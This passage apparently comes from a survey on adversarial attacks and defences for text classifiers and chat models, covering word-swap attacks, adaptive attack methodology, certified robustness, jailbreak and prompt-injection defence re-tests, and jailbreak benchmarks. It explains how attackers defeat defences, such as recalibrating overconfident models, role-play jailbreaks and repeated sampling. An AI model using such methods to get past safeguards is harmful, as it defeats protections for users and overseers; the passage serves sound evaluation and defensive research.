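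They ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows some of the results under TextFooler.

| Defence | News: before attack | News: after attack | Film reviews (IMDB): before attack | Film reviews: after attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Altered texts added to training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB (shifted word vectors) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
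| ASCC (vectors kept among synonyms) | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK (random masking) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

Li and colleagues' own method, FreeLB++, modifies FreeLB, which shifts the word vectors in several small steps and caps the total shift. FreeLB++ removes the cap and takes more steps. It had the highest accuracy in both after-attack columns and was slightly more accurate than undefended BERT on unaltered text. But the ranking depended on the attack. Against BERT-Attack on news, FreeLB++ kept 41.8% accuracy and came seventh of the eleven, behind RanMASK with 49.5%.

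Adding altered texts to the training data cut TextFooler's attack success rate on news from 79.6% to 58.9%, but in an experiment by Gupta, Blum and colleagues, adversarial training hardly reduced the rate. Li and colleagues point out that augmentation requires knowing the attack in advance, which may explain the difference. They also set tighter limits on the attacks.

A defence also does better when it is trained with the same synonym list that the attack uses. Several earlier papers had tested defences this way, though no real defender could count on having the attacker's list. Li and colleagues used different lists for the attack and the defence in their main comparison, then measured the effect of sharing one. With a shared list, accuracy on news under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC.

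### Defences that only block the search

In Li and colleagues' experiments, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler depended heavily on how it combined its predictions for the random variants. Accuracy was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the variants' scores, and 78.6% when it counted each variant's predicted label as a vote and used the share of votes as the score. Swapping one word seldom changes many votes, so the score stays near 100% and TextFooler cannot identify which swaps help. Li and colleagues used averaging in their main comparison because they knew of no effective attack on voting and thought a comparison with it could be unfair.

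A high score under attack can mean either that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack finds few of those that exist. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) built models for which they knew the second explanation was true.

A classifier first computes a raw score l_c, called a logit, for each label c. It then turns these into confidence scores:

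P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the logits for a film review are 3 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", which gives a confidence of 88% in "negative". If the attacker swaps a word and the first logit drops to 2, the confidence falls to 73%, so the attacker can see that the swap helped. If T is 0.05, the confidence is above 99.9999% both before and after the swap, which gives an attack program almost no sign that the swap helped.

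Temperature does not change the label, because dividing both logits by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. Every text that misleads the model at T = 1 still misleads it at T = 0.05, and the lower temperature only makes such texts harder to find.

An attacker with access to the logits can reverse this. They take a set of ordinary labelled texts and choose a new temperature that makes the model's confidence match how often it is right. They run the attack on this recalibrated copy, then use the resulting texts on the original model. Raina and colleagues tested the method on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. These are the accuracies after each attack:

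| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after recalibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Confidence raised on purpose | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| DDi adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD adversarial training, normalised gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| ASCC adversarial training, normalised gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% | 67.4% | 26.8% |

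The last three rows are more worrying than the second because nobody intended to distort the scores. DDi is a published training method that had shown promising results on images. One of its steps, which rescales the gradients during training, made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Adding the same step to two other methods had the same effect. Recalibration removed almost all the apparent protection against TextFooler, though two of the models kept a small advantage against DeepWordBug.

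An attacker without access to the DDi model's logits could prepare adversarial texts on an ordinary model and then use them against the DDi model. Raina and colleagues found that this also lowered the DDi model's accuracy, but by less than recalibration did.

They also found that training at a temperature of 200 gives a smaller but real improvement. The high temperature brings the confidence scores for the labels close together, so the model has to push the logits further apart to compensate, and an attacker has to move them further to change the label. Even after recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a similar model trained at the normal temperature. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point.

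### Testing with an adaptive attack

Researchers have tuned existing attacks to the models and defences they already knew. A new defence can disrupt one step of such an attack without making the model less error-prone, as happened with the distorted confidence scores. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because its designers know how the defence works and look for a way round it. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks are of very little use. The rest of their advice forms a procedure, and a comment filter that rewrites each comment before classifying it can serve as an example.

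The developers begin with a threat model. They might assume an attacker who wants to publish an abusive comment, can misspell or replace words, and sees only whether the comment appears. The threat model can limit what the attacker sees and changes, but not how long or how cleverly they work. Carlini points out in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that anyone who can compute 100 steps of an attack can also compute 1,000. The threat model can, however, include a cap on comments per account, because the site can enforce it.

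The attacker also knows how the rewriter works. Developers may keep a value secret only if they can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random choices for every comment meet this standard, but a fixed random number added to every score does not, because an attacker can compare the scores with what they should have been and subtract the difference.

The attack has to target the whole system. Running TextFooler on the classifier alone and then passing the results through the rewriter tests the defence only against an attacker who doesn't know about the rewriter. An adaptive attacker searches for comments that get past both the rewriter and the classifier. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages over many random draws. If one part has no usable gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation during the search or switches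 to a method that needs only the outputs.

Some simple checks can expose a weak attack. Allowing an attack more steps or more changes should never lower its success rate, and very large changes should reduce the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that uses only the model's outputs. In the RobTest results for RoBERTa, the search that could use confidence scores was the weaker one, which shows why such checks are useful.

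Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting a text as safe only if it survives every attack. Li and colleagues instead report each attack separately. FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy on news texts under TextFooler and 41.8% under BERT-Attack, so at most 41.8% of the texts withstood both, and probably fewer.

The developers then publish the code and the trained model so that others can try to break the defence without first rebuilding it. Carlini and colleagues mention one group that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. Code alone may not be enough. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 papers on image defences with public code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run.

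Completing the checklist by Carlini and colleagues does not guarantee a sound test. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences do not meet them all.

### Thirteen image defences

The share of new image defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences and attacked each one under its own threat model to find out whether the defences had become more robust.

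They defeated all thirteen defences. Accuracy under attack fell well below the published figures, in most cases to the level of an undefended model. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, adds that in ten of the thirteen papers the researchers had tried an adaptive attack of their own.

One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the gradients change abruptly and are no longer useful for finding an attack. Its designers intended this, but it hinders the search in much the same way as overconfidence did in the text models.

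Other researchers had tested their own defences with attacks that maximised a badly chosen quantity. An attack program usually maximises some quantity that stands in for the model being wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found that some of the chosen quantities could reach their highest value while the model was still right, so even a perfect search would have failed. Their own attacks worked better without any new techniques, and were simpler than those in the original papers. Some researchers had also combined a new defence with adversarial training, and the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone.

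All but one of the teams behind the defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for image defences in general. They also accept that some of the ideas may work in another form. Still, *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty published image defences that later work has shown to be ineffective, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) states that most defences eventually failed against stronger attacks.

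Carlini attributes this partly to incentives. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Each large conference was also receiving 50 to 100 defence papers at the time, more than the available experts could review.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. AI agents can now automate some of this work. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a group of agents broke 37% of the real image defences and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching. Those agents used much weaker models than those available in late 2026.

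In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences meant to protect chat models against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new prompt injections against AI agents and compared them with a fixed set. When a filter called PIGuard protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed set succeeded 6.6% of the time and the new injections 14.8%. Most of the attacks still failed, but the filter also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, from 46.7% to 25.0%.

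*AgentDyn* (2026) tested hand-made adaptive injections on three models from 2025, and they succeeded between 2.1% and 5.6% of the time. The models may be that robust, or the attacks may have been too weak. *AgentDyn* leans towards the second explanation and says that finding strong attacks is a problem for the whole field.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that determined experts can beat may still be worth having. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer gives up when getting past the filter costs more than the message will earn, so a filter can work by making evasion unprofitable. Carlini would rather see papers on modest defences that work against a restricted attacker than on broken defences presented as stopping every attacker, but he finds that conferences seldom accept the modest kind.

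The re-tests do not settle this question, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not aim to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. This standard is sensible for protecting something very valuable, but a day on a cluster would be an absurd amount of computing just to post one insult.

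Papers on text defences usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries sent to the model. In Li and colleagues' comparison on full-length film reviews, the SAFER defence raised the TextFooler attack's average from 488 queries to 1,702. Whether this increase matters depends on the system. A site that blocks users after a few failed comments would stop an attacker who needed either number of queries, and someone working on a private copy of the filter would barely notice the difference.

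The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures how long experts take to break the defences of chat models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for the later one, an expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of such requests. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes what is probably the same change in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

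This is good evidence that safeguards can make models harder to break, but the effect is far from general. Davies also reports that getting past the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with publicly available weights were 15 times easier to break. More capable models were hardly more resistant, so he credits the gains to the work developers put into safeguards. The institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

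*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) combines the hours needed to get past an AI assistant's safeguards with other evidence to calculate how much risk releasing the assistant adds. The developer first estimates the risk without the release, from how long it would take to cause the harm by other means and how many people would be willing to spend that time. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant available, reduced according to how long people would have to search for a hole in its safeguards. The added risk is the second estimate minus the first.

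The number of abusive comments a defence prevents can depend heavily on how long people are willing to spend getting around it. Suppose 1,000 people each want to post one abusive comment, and a new defence raises the time this takes from 2 minutes to 20. If 900 of them would spend 2 minutes but only 100 would spend 20, the defence prevents 800 comments. If 850 would spend 20 minutes, it prevents only 50. If the first person to succeed tells the others which spelling worked, it may prevent hardly any.

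The effort needed to break a defence also has to be measured with attackers who know about it. Raina and colleagues' overconfident model would have seemed hard to attack by the usual measure, since TextFooler failed on most of the reviews. But an attacker could remove that protection with one adjustment to the temperature, which they could work out from unaltered reviews.

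## Mathematical guarantees for text models

Certified robustness methods prove that no change within a defined set can alter the model's answer on a particular text. A failed attack does not show this, because a better one might still succeed. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the set, but it does not cover other texts.

The most direct way to prove that a model is robust would be to run it on every permitted version of the text, but there are usually far too many. A 20-word review with five choices for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three years. Real reviews are often longer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median IMDB film review in its experiments had 10³¹ permitted versions.

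Checking every altered version of a text is feasible if the attacker can make only a few changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for short film reviews with up to three typing errors, each of which replaced a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. One review required 1.4 million runs of the model. An adversarially trained model kept 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but only 25.8% when they checked every version. The model therefore misclassified at least one version of about two-thirds of the reviews that withstood the attack.

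### Interval bounds

Both 2019 papers use interval bound propagation to avoid checking every version of the text individually. For every number inside the network, the method computes a lower and an upper limit that hold for all permitted versions. If the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score, no permitted change can alter the model's answer.

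Suppose a single-layer classifier represents each word by two numbers. It has to classify the review "Great film", in which an attacker may replace "great" with "fine" or "terrific" and "film" with "movie". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---:|---:|
| great | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| terrific | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| movie | 0.0 | 0.2 |

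The classifier doubles the sum of the first numbers, subtracts the sum of the second numbers, and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero. "Great film" scores 2 × (0.9 + 0.1) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.7.

The method first finds the range of each number. In the first position, the first number can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second anything from 0.1 to 0.6. In the second position, the ranges are 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The score is lowest when the first numbers are as small as possible and the second numbers as large as possible:

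2 × (0.5 + 0.0) − (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.2.

This is above zero, so the classifier must label all six versions of the review as positive.

The lowest score of any real version is 0.7, for "fine movie". The computed limit is lower because it combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "terrific", and no permitted word has both. If the classifier required a score above 0.5 for "positive", all six versions would still pass, but the method could not prove it.

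In a deeper network, the limits from each layer become the input ranges for the next, and they can get looser at every step. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the limits became too loose to be useful for BERT.

Even for small networks, the method works well only if developers train the model for it. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × upper limit on the worst-case error,

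where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the worst case gets. They then ran the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews. These are the results for a convolutional network, a fairly small kind of model:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Altered texts added to training data | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
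| Training with interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model provably classifies correctly in every permitted version. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns, because the attack may miss some harmful versions and the proof may fail for some safe texts. These columns differ by less than one percentage point for the model trained with interval bounds, but for the model trained on altered texts, the true figure could be between 0.3% and 35.2%.

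Obtaining the guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy by eight percentage points and made training take two to four times as long. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the genetic attack took more than three hours.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds a proof of robustness to defences that vote over many random variants of a text. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces the words in thousands of copies of a text, drawing each replacement from a set of up to 100 related words, and returns the label that the model predicts most often.

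The guarantee comes from limiting how far an attacker can shift the vote. Suppose the attacker changes "great" to "terrific". The program now draws random replacements from the set for "terrific", but if the two sets share 95% of their words, most of the draws could equally have come from the original set. Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its permitted synonyms. An attacker who may change all L words can then raise or lower any label's share of the vote by at most

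q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_L.

If p_A is the correct label's share and p_B is the runner-up's, the answer cannot change as long as

p_A − p_B − 2q > 0.

The 2 is there because the attacker might take votes from the correct label and give them to the runner-up.

For example, suppose a text has two replaceable words, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Then q = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. If the vote is 80% to 20%, the result is 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.29 = 0.31, and the text gets a certificate. If the vote is 60% to 40%, the result is −0.09, and the text does not get one.

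Ye and colleagues estimated the vote from 5,000 copies, so they also subtracted an allowance for sampling error, which would be about 0.05 in this example. The certificate is therefore statistical, and the method has at most a 1% chance of certifying a text that does not qualify. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the underlying model can still misclassify an individual copy.

Long texts need almost complete overlap. If every overlap were 99%, a text with 69 replaceable words could not be certified even if the vote were unanimous. Ye and colleagues increased the overlap by drawing the sets from words linked through chains of synonyms. With a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% ordinary accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of up to 100 raised certified accuracy to 81.2% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With sets of up to 1,000,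 the random changes damaged the texts so much that ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

Certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35% with BERT. An undefended BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. The method did much worse on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where the convolutional network's certified accuracy was 24.9%.

### Mistakes in the list of permitted changes

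A certificate depends on its list of synonyms, so certified accuracies are comparable only if they refer to the same list. When Ye and colleagues ran Jia and colleagues' method on IMDB reviews, they got a certified accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 74.2% in the original paper. Much of the gap is probably because the two groups defined synonyms differently.

Attackers do not have to keep to the certificate's list of synonyms. This is one reason why SAFER's accuracy on IMDB reviews under the TextFooler attack, 39.5% in Li and colleagues' comparison, could be less than half the certified figure. The other is that Li and colleagues averaged the model's scores, while the certificate covers only predictions made by vote. Someone trying to get past a comment filter could also misspell an insult as "idiiot", which neither SAFER's list nor TextFooler's would include.

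A synonym list can also allow too many swaps. People often find that automatic synonym swaps change a text's meaning, and a certificate that covers such a swap guarantees the same answer for texts that should get different ones. Chains of synonyms make this worse. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by such chains as identical, which would have made the model robust automatically. But 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

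### Certificates for large language models

Work on large language models mostly uses randomised methods, which do not require tracking limits through billions of parameters but do require running the model many times for each text. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 altered copies of each text to certify the answers of GPT-3.5. On average, the certificates covered the replacement of 1.58 words in short film reviews, 3.51 in news texts and 1.16 in school mathematics problems.

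These certificates are weaker than they appear. They apply to a shortened text in which a language model has kept only the most important words, and an attacker who changes the full text could affect which words the model keeps. The formula also multiplies the attacker's largest possible effect by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 assumes that the model's answers tend to stay the same after a swap, which is part of what the certificate should prove.

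The proof also wrongly assumes that changing a word has no effect on a copy in which the program has hidden that word. The program fills the space with a synonym of the hidden word, so the change can still affect the copy.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, tried to certify that Meta's Llama 3 8B model would still refuse a harmful request that an attacker had edited. The defence hides a random selection of the request's tokens (words or parts of words), has the model decide whether to refuse, and repeats this 100,000 times. The full set of certification tests took about 450 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

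When the model received 70% of the tokens, the reported certificates covered a median of eight edited tokens, and the model scored 67.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When it received 10%, the median rose to 28, but the MMLU score fell to 34.2%.

However, the formula behind these figures does not match the paper's own proof. Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the edited tokens. The proof requires

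p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ,

but the theorem and the program use 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to satisfy. If the model sees 70% of the tokens and the attacker edits one, ρ is 0.3, and the proof requires a margin above 1.4. No vote can have a margin above 1, so this setting cannot certify even a single edit. With 10% of the tokens visible, the proof allows at most six edits. The method may still work against known attacks, but the reported guarantees do not hold.

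*Erase-and-check*, an earlier defence against jailbreaks from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), assumes that the attacker adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. It deletes one token at a time from the end, up to a set limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened prompt. If the added string is within the limit, one of the shortened prompts is the original request, so the defence detects the attack at least as often as the filter detects the original request on its own. Each deleted token requires another run of the filter, and each run is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

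*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM, a randomised defence that changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. If the changes break the jailbreak in 70% of copies on average, at least half of ten copies will be safe about 95% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time if the changes break it in only 10% of copies. The original guarantee assumes that changing some fixed number of characters in the attacker's string always breaks the jailbreak.

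Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that this assumption rarely holds and instead allow a small probability that the jailbreak survives. They use experiments with known attacks to estimate how often jailbreaks survive, so an attack that behaves differently could invalidate the guarantee.

Fluent prompts, such as role-play scenarios, do not satisfy either defence's assumptions. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 100 such prompts on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Deleting up to half of the prompt worked no better than deleting a tenth. Small differences between these averages mean little, because four of the six models refused every prompt without a defence. The attackers did not adapt their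 prompts to the defences, so these results may understate how often such attacks can succeed.

Other recent certificates cover different kinds of change. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) addresses random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning. This is useful for reliability, but the guarantee does not extend to an attacker who chooses the worst change. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text, including an agent's calls to software tools, against tampering with the training data.

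### Why open-ended prompts are hard to certify

A certificate for a film review starts from an existing text and a list of changes that should not affect its label. A person writing a jailbreak has no original text to stay close to and can put the same request into a story, spread it over several messages or translate it. These prompts share a purpose, but nobody has a formula that includes every prompt with that purpose and excludes all others.

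The number of changed words is a poor measure of whether two requests mean the same thing. Changing one word turns "How do I build a bomb?" into "How do I build a boat?", so a model that provably refuses every one-word variant of the first question must also refuse the second. A role-play version of the first question may differ from it by hundreds of words, and a limit large enough to include that version would also include almost every short question.

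The output causes a similar difficulty, because a change in the answer is exactly defined for a classifier's label but not for a passage of text. Methods for proving robustness to jailbreaks therefore reduce each response to "refused" or "complied", and the proofs are only as reliable as the program that assigns these labels.

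## Jailbreak benchmarks and audits of attack success rates

Jailbreaks are hard to measure, and robustness against them is hard to prove, because a person or program has to decide whether each response counts as a refusal. A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare attacks, defences and models. It fixes the harmful requests, the models under attack (the targets), the number of attempts an attacker gets at each request and the method for deciding what counts as a refusal.

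The attack success rate (ASR) tends to be higher if the requests are mild, the targets are weakly protected, the attacker has many attempts or the judge is lenient. Two papers can therefore report very different ASRs for the same attack even if neither contains a mistake.

### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2026

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all from 2024, are still common points of reference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares them and introduces a newer test from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents another test, Security Cube.

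| Benchmark | Requests | Targets | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 harmful tasks | 33 models and defences | A classifier trained for the purpose |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | A fixed public set | Four models | A language model that labels responses safe or unsafe |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | Chosen after a comparison of several developers' rules | Models chosen to help test the judge | A score for refusal, specificity and convincingness |
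| MLCommons v1.0 (2026) | 264, in 11 categories of harm | Eight models with public weights | Several language models that rate responses on two scales |
| Security Cube (2026) | 200 from HarmBench | Ten models from 2023 to 2025 | GPT-4o and the classifier Llama Guard, with people settling disagreements |

The HarmBench figures come from Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026). Papers that report results on HarmBench often use only part of it. Security Cube uses 200 requests, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, uses a random sample of 100.

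The benchmarks also differ in how they handle attempts. JailbreakBench sets standard threat models and publishes the attackers' prompts so others can rerun them. For the MLCommons test, researchers prepared the attack prompts in advance, and each target answered each prompt once. Security Cube kept the settings from each attack's original paper and capped conversations at 20 turns, so some attacks had far more chances than others. It reports token use separately. Against one small Llama model, attacks used from about 900 to about 444,000 tokens.

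HarmBench and JailbreakBench count each response as a success or a failure. StrongREJECT was a reaction to this binary scoring, because a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. Its judge gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses by how specific and convincing they are.

The MLCommons judge uses two scales from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is unsafe, as is one that endorses the crime without useful detail. StrongREJECT would give the second response a low score.

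### Results from the two newer benchmarks

MLCommons took its requests from a public set of about 12,000. Maple and colleagues ran these on 12 models and kept the requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, favouring those that most of the other models had answered safely. Two people then picked 24 requests for each category. This selection leaves room for an attack to increase unsafe answers, but the results therefore do not estimate how often models answer harmful requests in general.

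Each target received every request unchanged and in attacked versions. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues call the "resilience gap". Attacks that used role-play or templates had an average success rate of 35.7%, while those that encoded or slightly altered the text succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

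Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to understand disguised answers. Only the first explanation would mean that the models are robust, and the data cannot distinguish it from the other two.

In Security Cube, the average ASR over 13 attacks ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% for a small Mistral model. An average of this kind can hide a serious weakness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23.2%, but one attack that disguises the request as a different task succeeded against it 79.5% of the time. An attacker who can choose a method would choose that one. (Xu and colleagues' text gives Claude's average as about 17%, but the 13 rates in their table average 23.2%.)

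HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on its requests. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote new requests that overlapped with it as little as possible. On these, the average attack success rate rose to roughly 25% against o1-mini but barely changed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models still did better than the older ones, so exposure to HarmBench cannot explain their whole lead, though it may explain some of o1-mini's.

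MLCommons deals with this risk by keeping its attack prompts secret and letting approved auditors examine them. The secrecy protects the test but prevents most researchers from checking the results.

Security Cube also scores an attack's stability. For each of 12 requests, Xu and colleagues generated ten attack prompts and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes, with a low value meaning a stable attack. An attack that fails all ten times gets the same perfect score of zero as one that succeeds all ten times, so the stability score is informative only alongside the success rate.

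### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) can show that one attack is more effective or one model safer. They start with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Researchers use these figures to estimate survival among future patients. If the new drug's figure were for two years and the old drug's for three, the comparison would be meaningless, however many patients took part.

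An ASR is likewise an estimate made from a sample. To define what it estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues specify three things:

- s, the success criteria, which state exactly what kind of response counts as a successful attack;
- 𝒟, the distribution of goals, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent;
- 𝒞, the conditions, including the attacker's access, resources and permitted attempts.

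These, together with a rule for combining several attempts, determine α, the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from 𝒟. Researchers cannot observe α directly, so they estimate it using a limited list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge J in place of s.

A comparison of two ASRs then has to meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two values of α. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR accurately measures its α. If either condition fails, larger samples will not fix the problem, just as more patients would not make two-year survival comparable with three-year survival.

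Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), who tested two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The other used gradients to search for text to add to the request. The reported attack success rates were 89% for the first and 31% for the second, and Huang, Gupta and colleagues concluded that the first was more effective.

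The two attacks had different numbers of chances to succeed. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For the second attack, they ran 500 steps of gradient search but generated only one response, from the final prompt. The 89% therefore estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% how often a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also try 392 of the prompts produced during the search.

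Chouldechova and colleagues give, as one example of invalid measurement, a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu, Liu and colleagues. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any developer would forbid. Chouldechova's team judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The high attack success rate reported for this category, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is therefore poor evidence that those models were unsafe.

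AdvBench (2023), a widely used set of harmful requests, has a milder form of this problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the set includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend testing only on requests that most developers would want their models to refuse.

### The effect of repeated attempts

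Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400. The attack is no better at 400 attempts than at one, since each attempt is still as likely to fail.

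The formula applies to a single request, and using the average p for a whole list can give the wrong answer. Suppose half the requests in a list never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts. The average is 1%, but after 90 attempts the expected ASR is only about 42%, because more attempts never help with the first half. The formula also does not describe attacks that learn from each failure, since their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

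This difference between requests explains a result that Chouldechova and colleagues found when they repeated part of the 2023 experiment at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a chat model's choice of words is. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature.

Two extreme cases show how this can happen. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and 80 never do, the ASR is 20% for one attempt and still 20% for 49. If each of the 100 succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR is 20% for one attempt but nearly 100% for 49. Higher temperatures moved the models towards the second case, giving more requests a small chance of success. The best-of-49 rate therefore rose because more random sampling was combined with many attempts.

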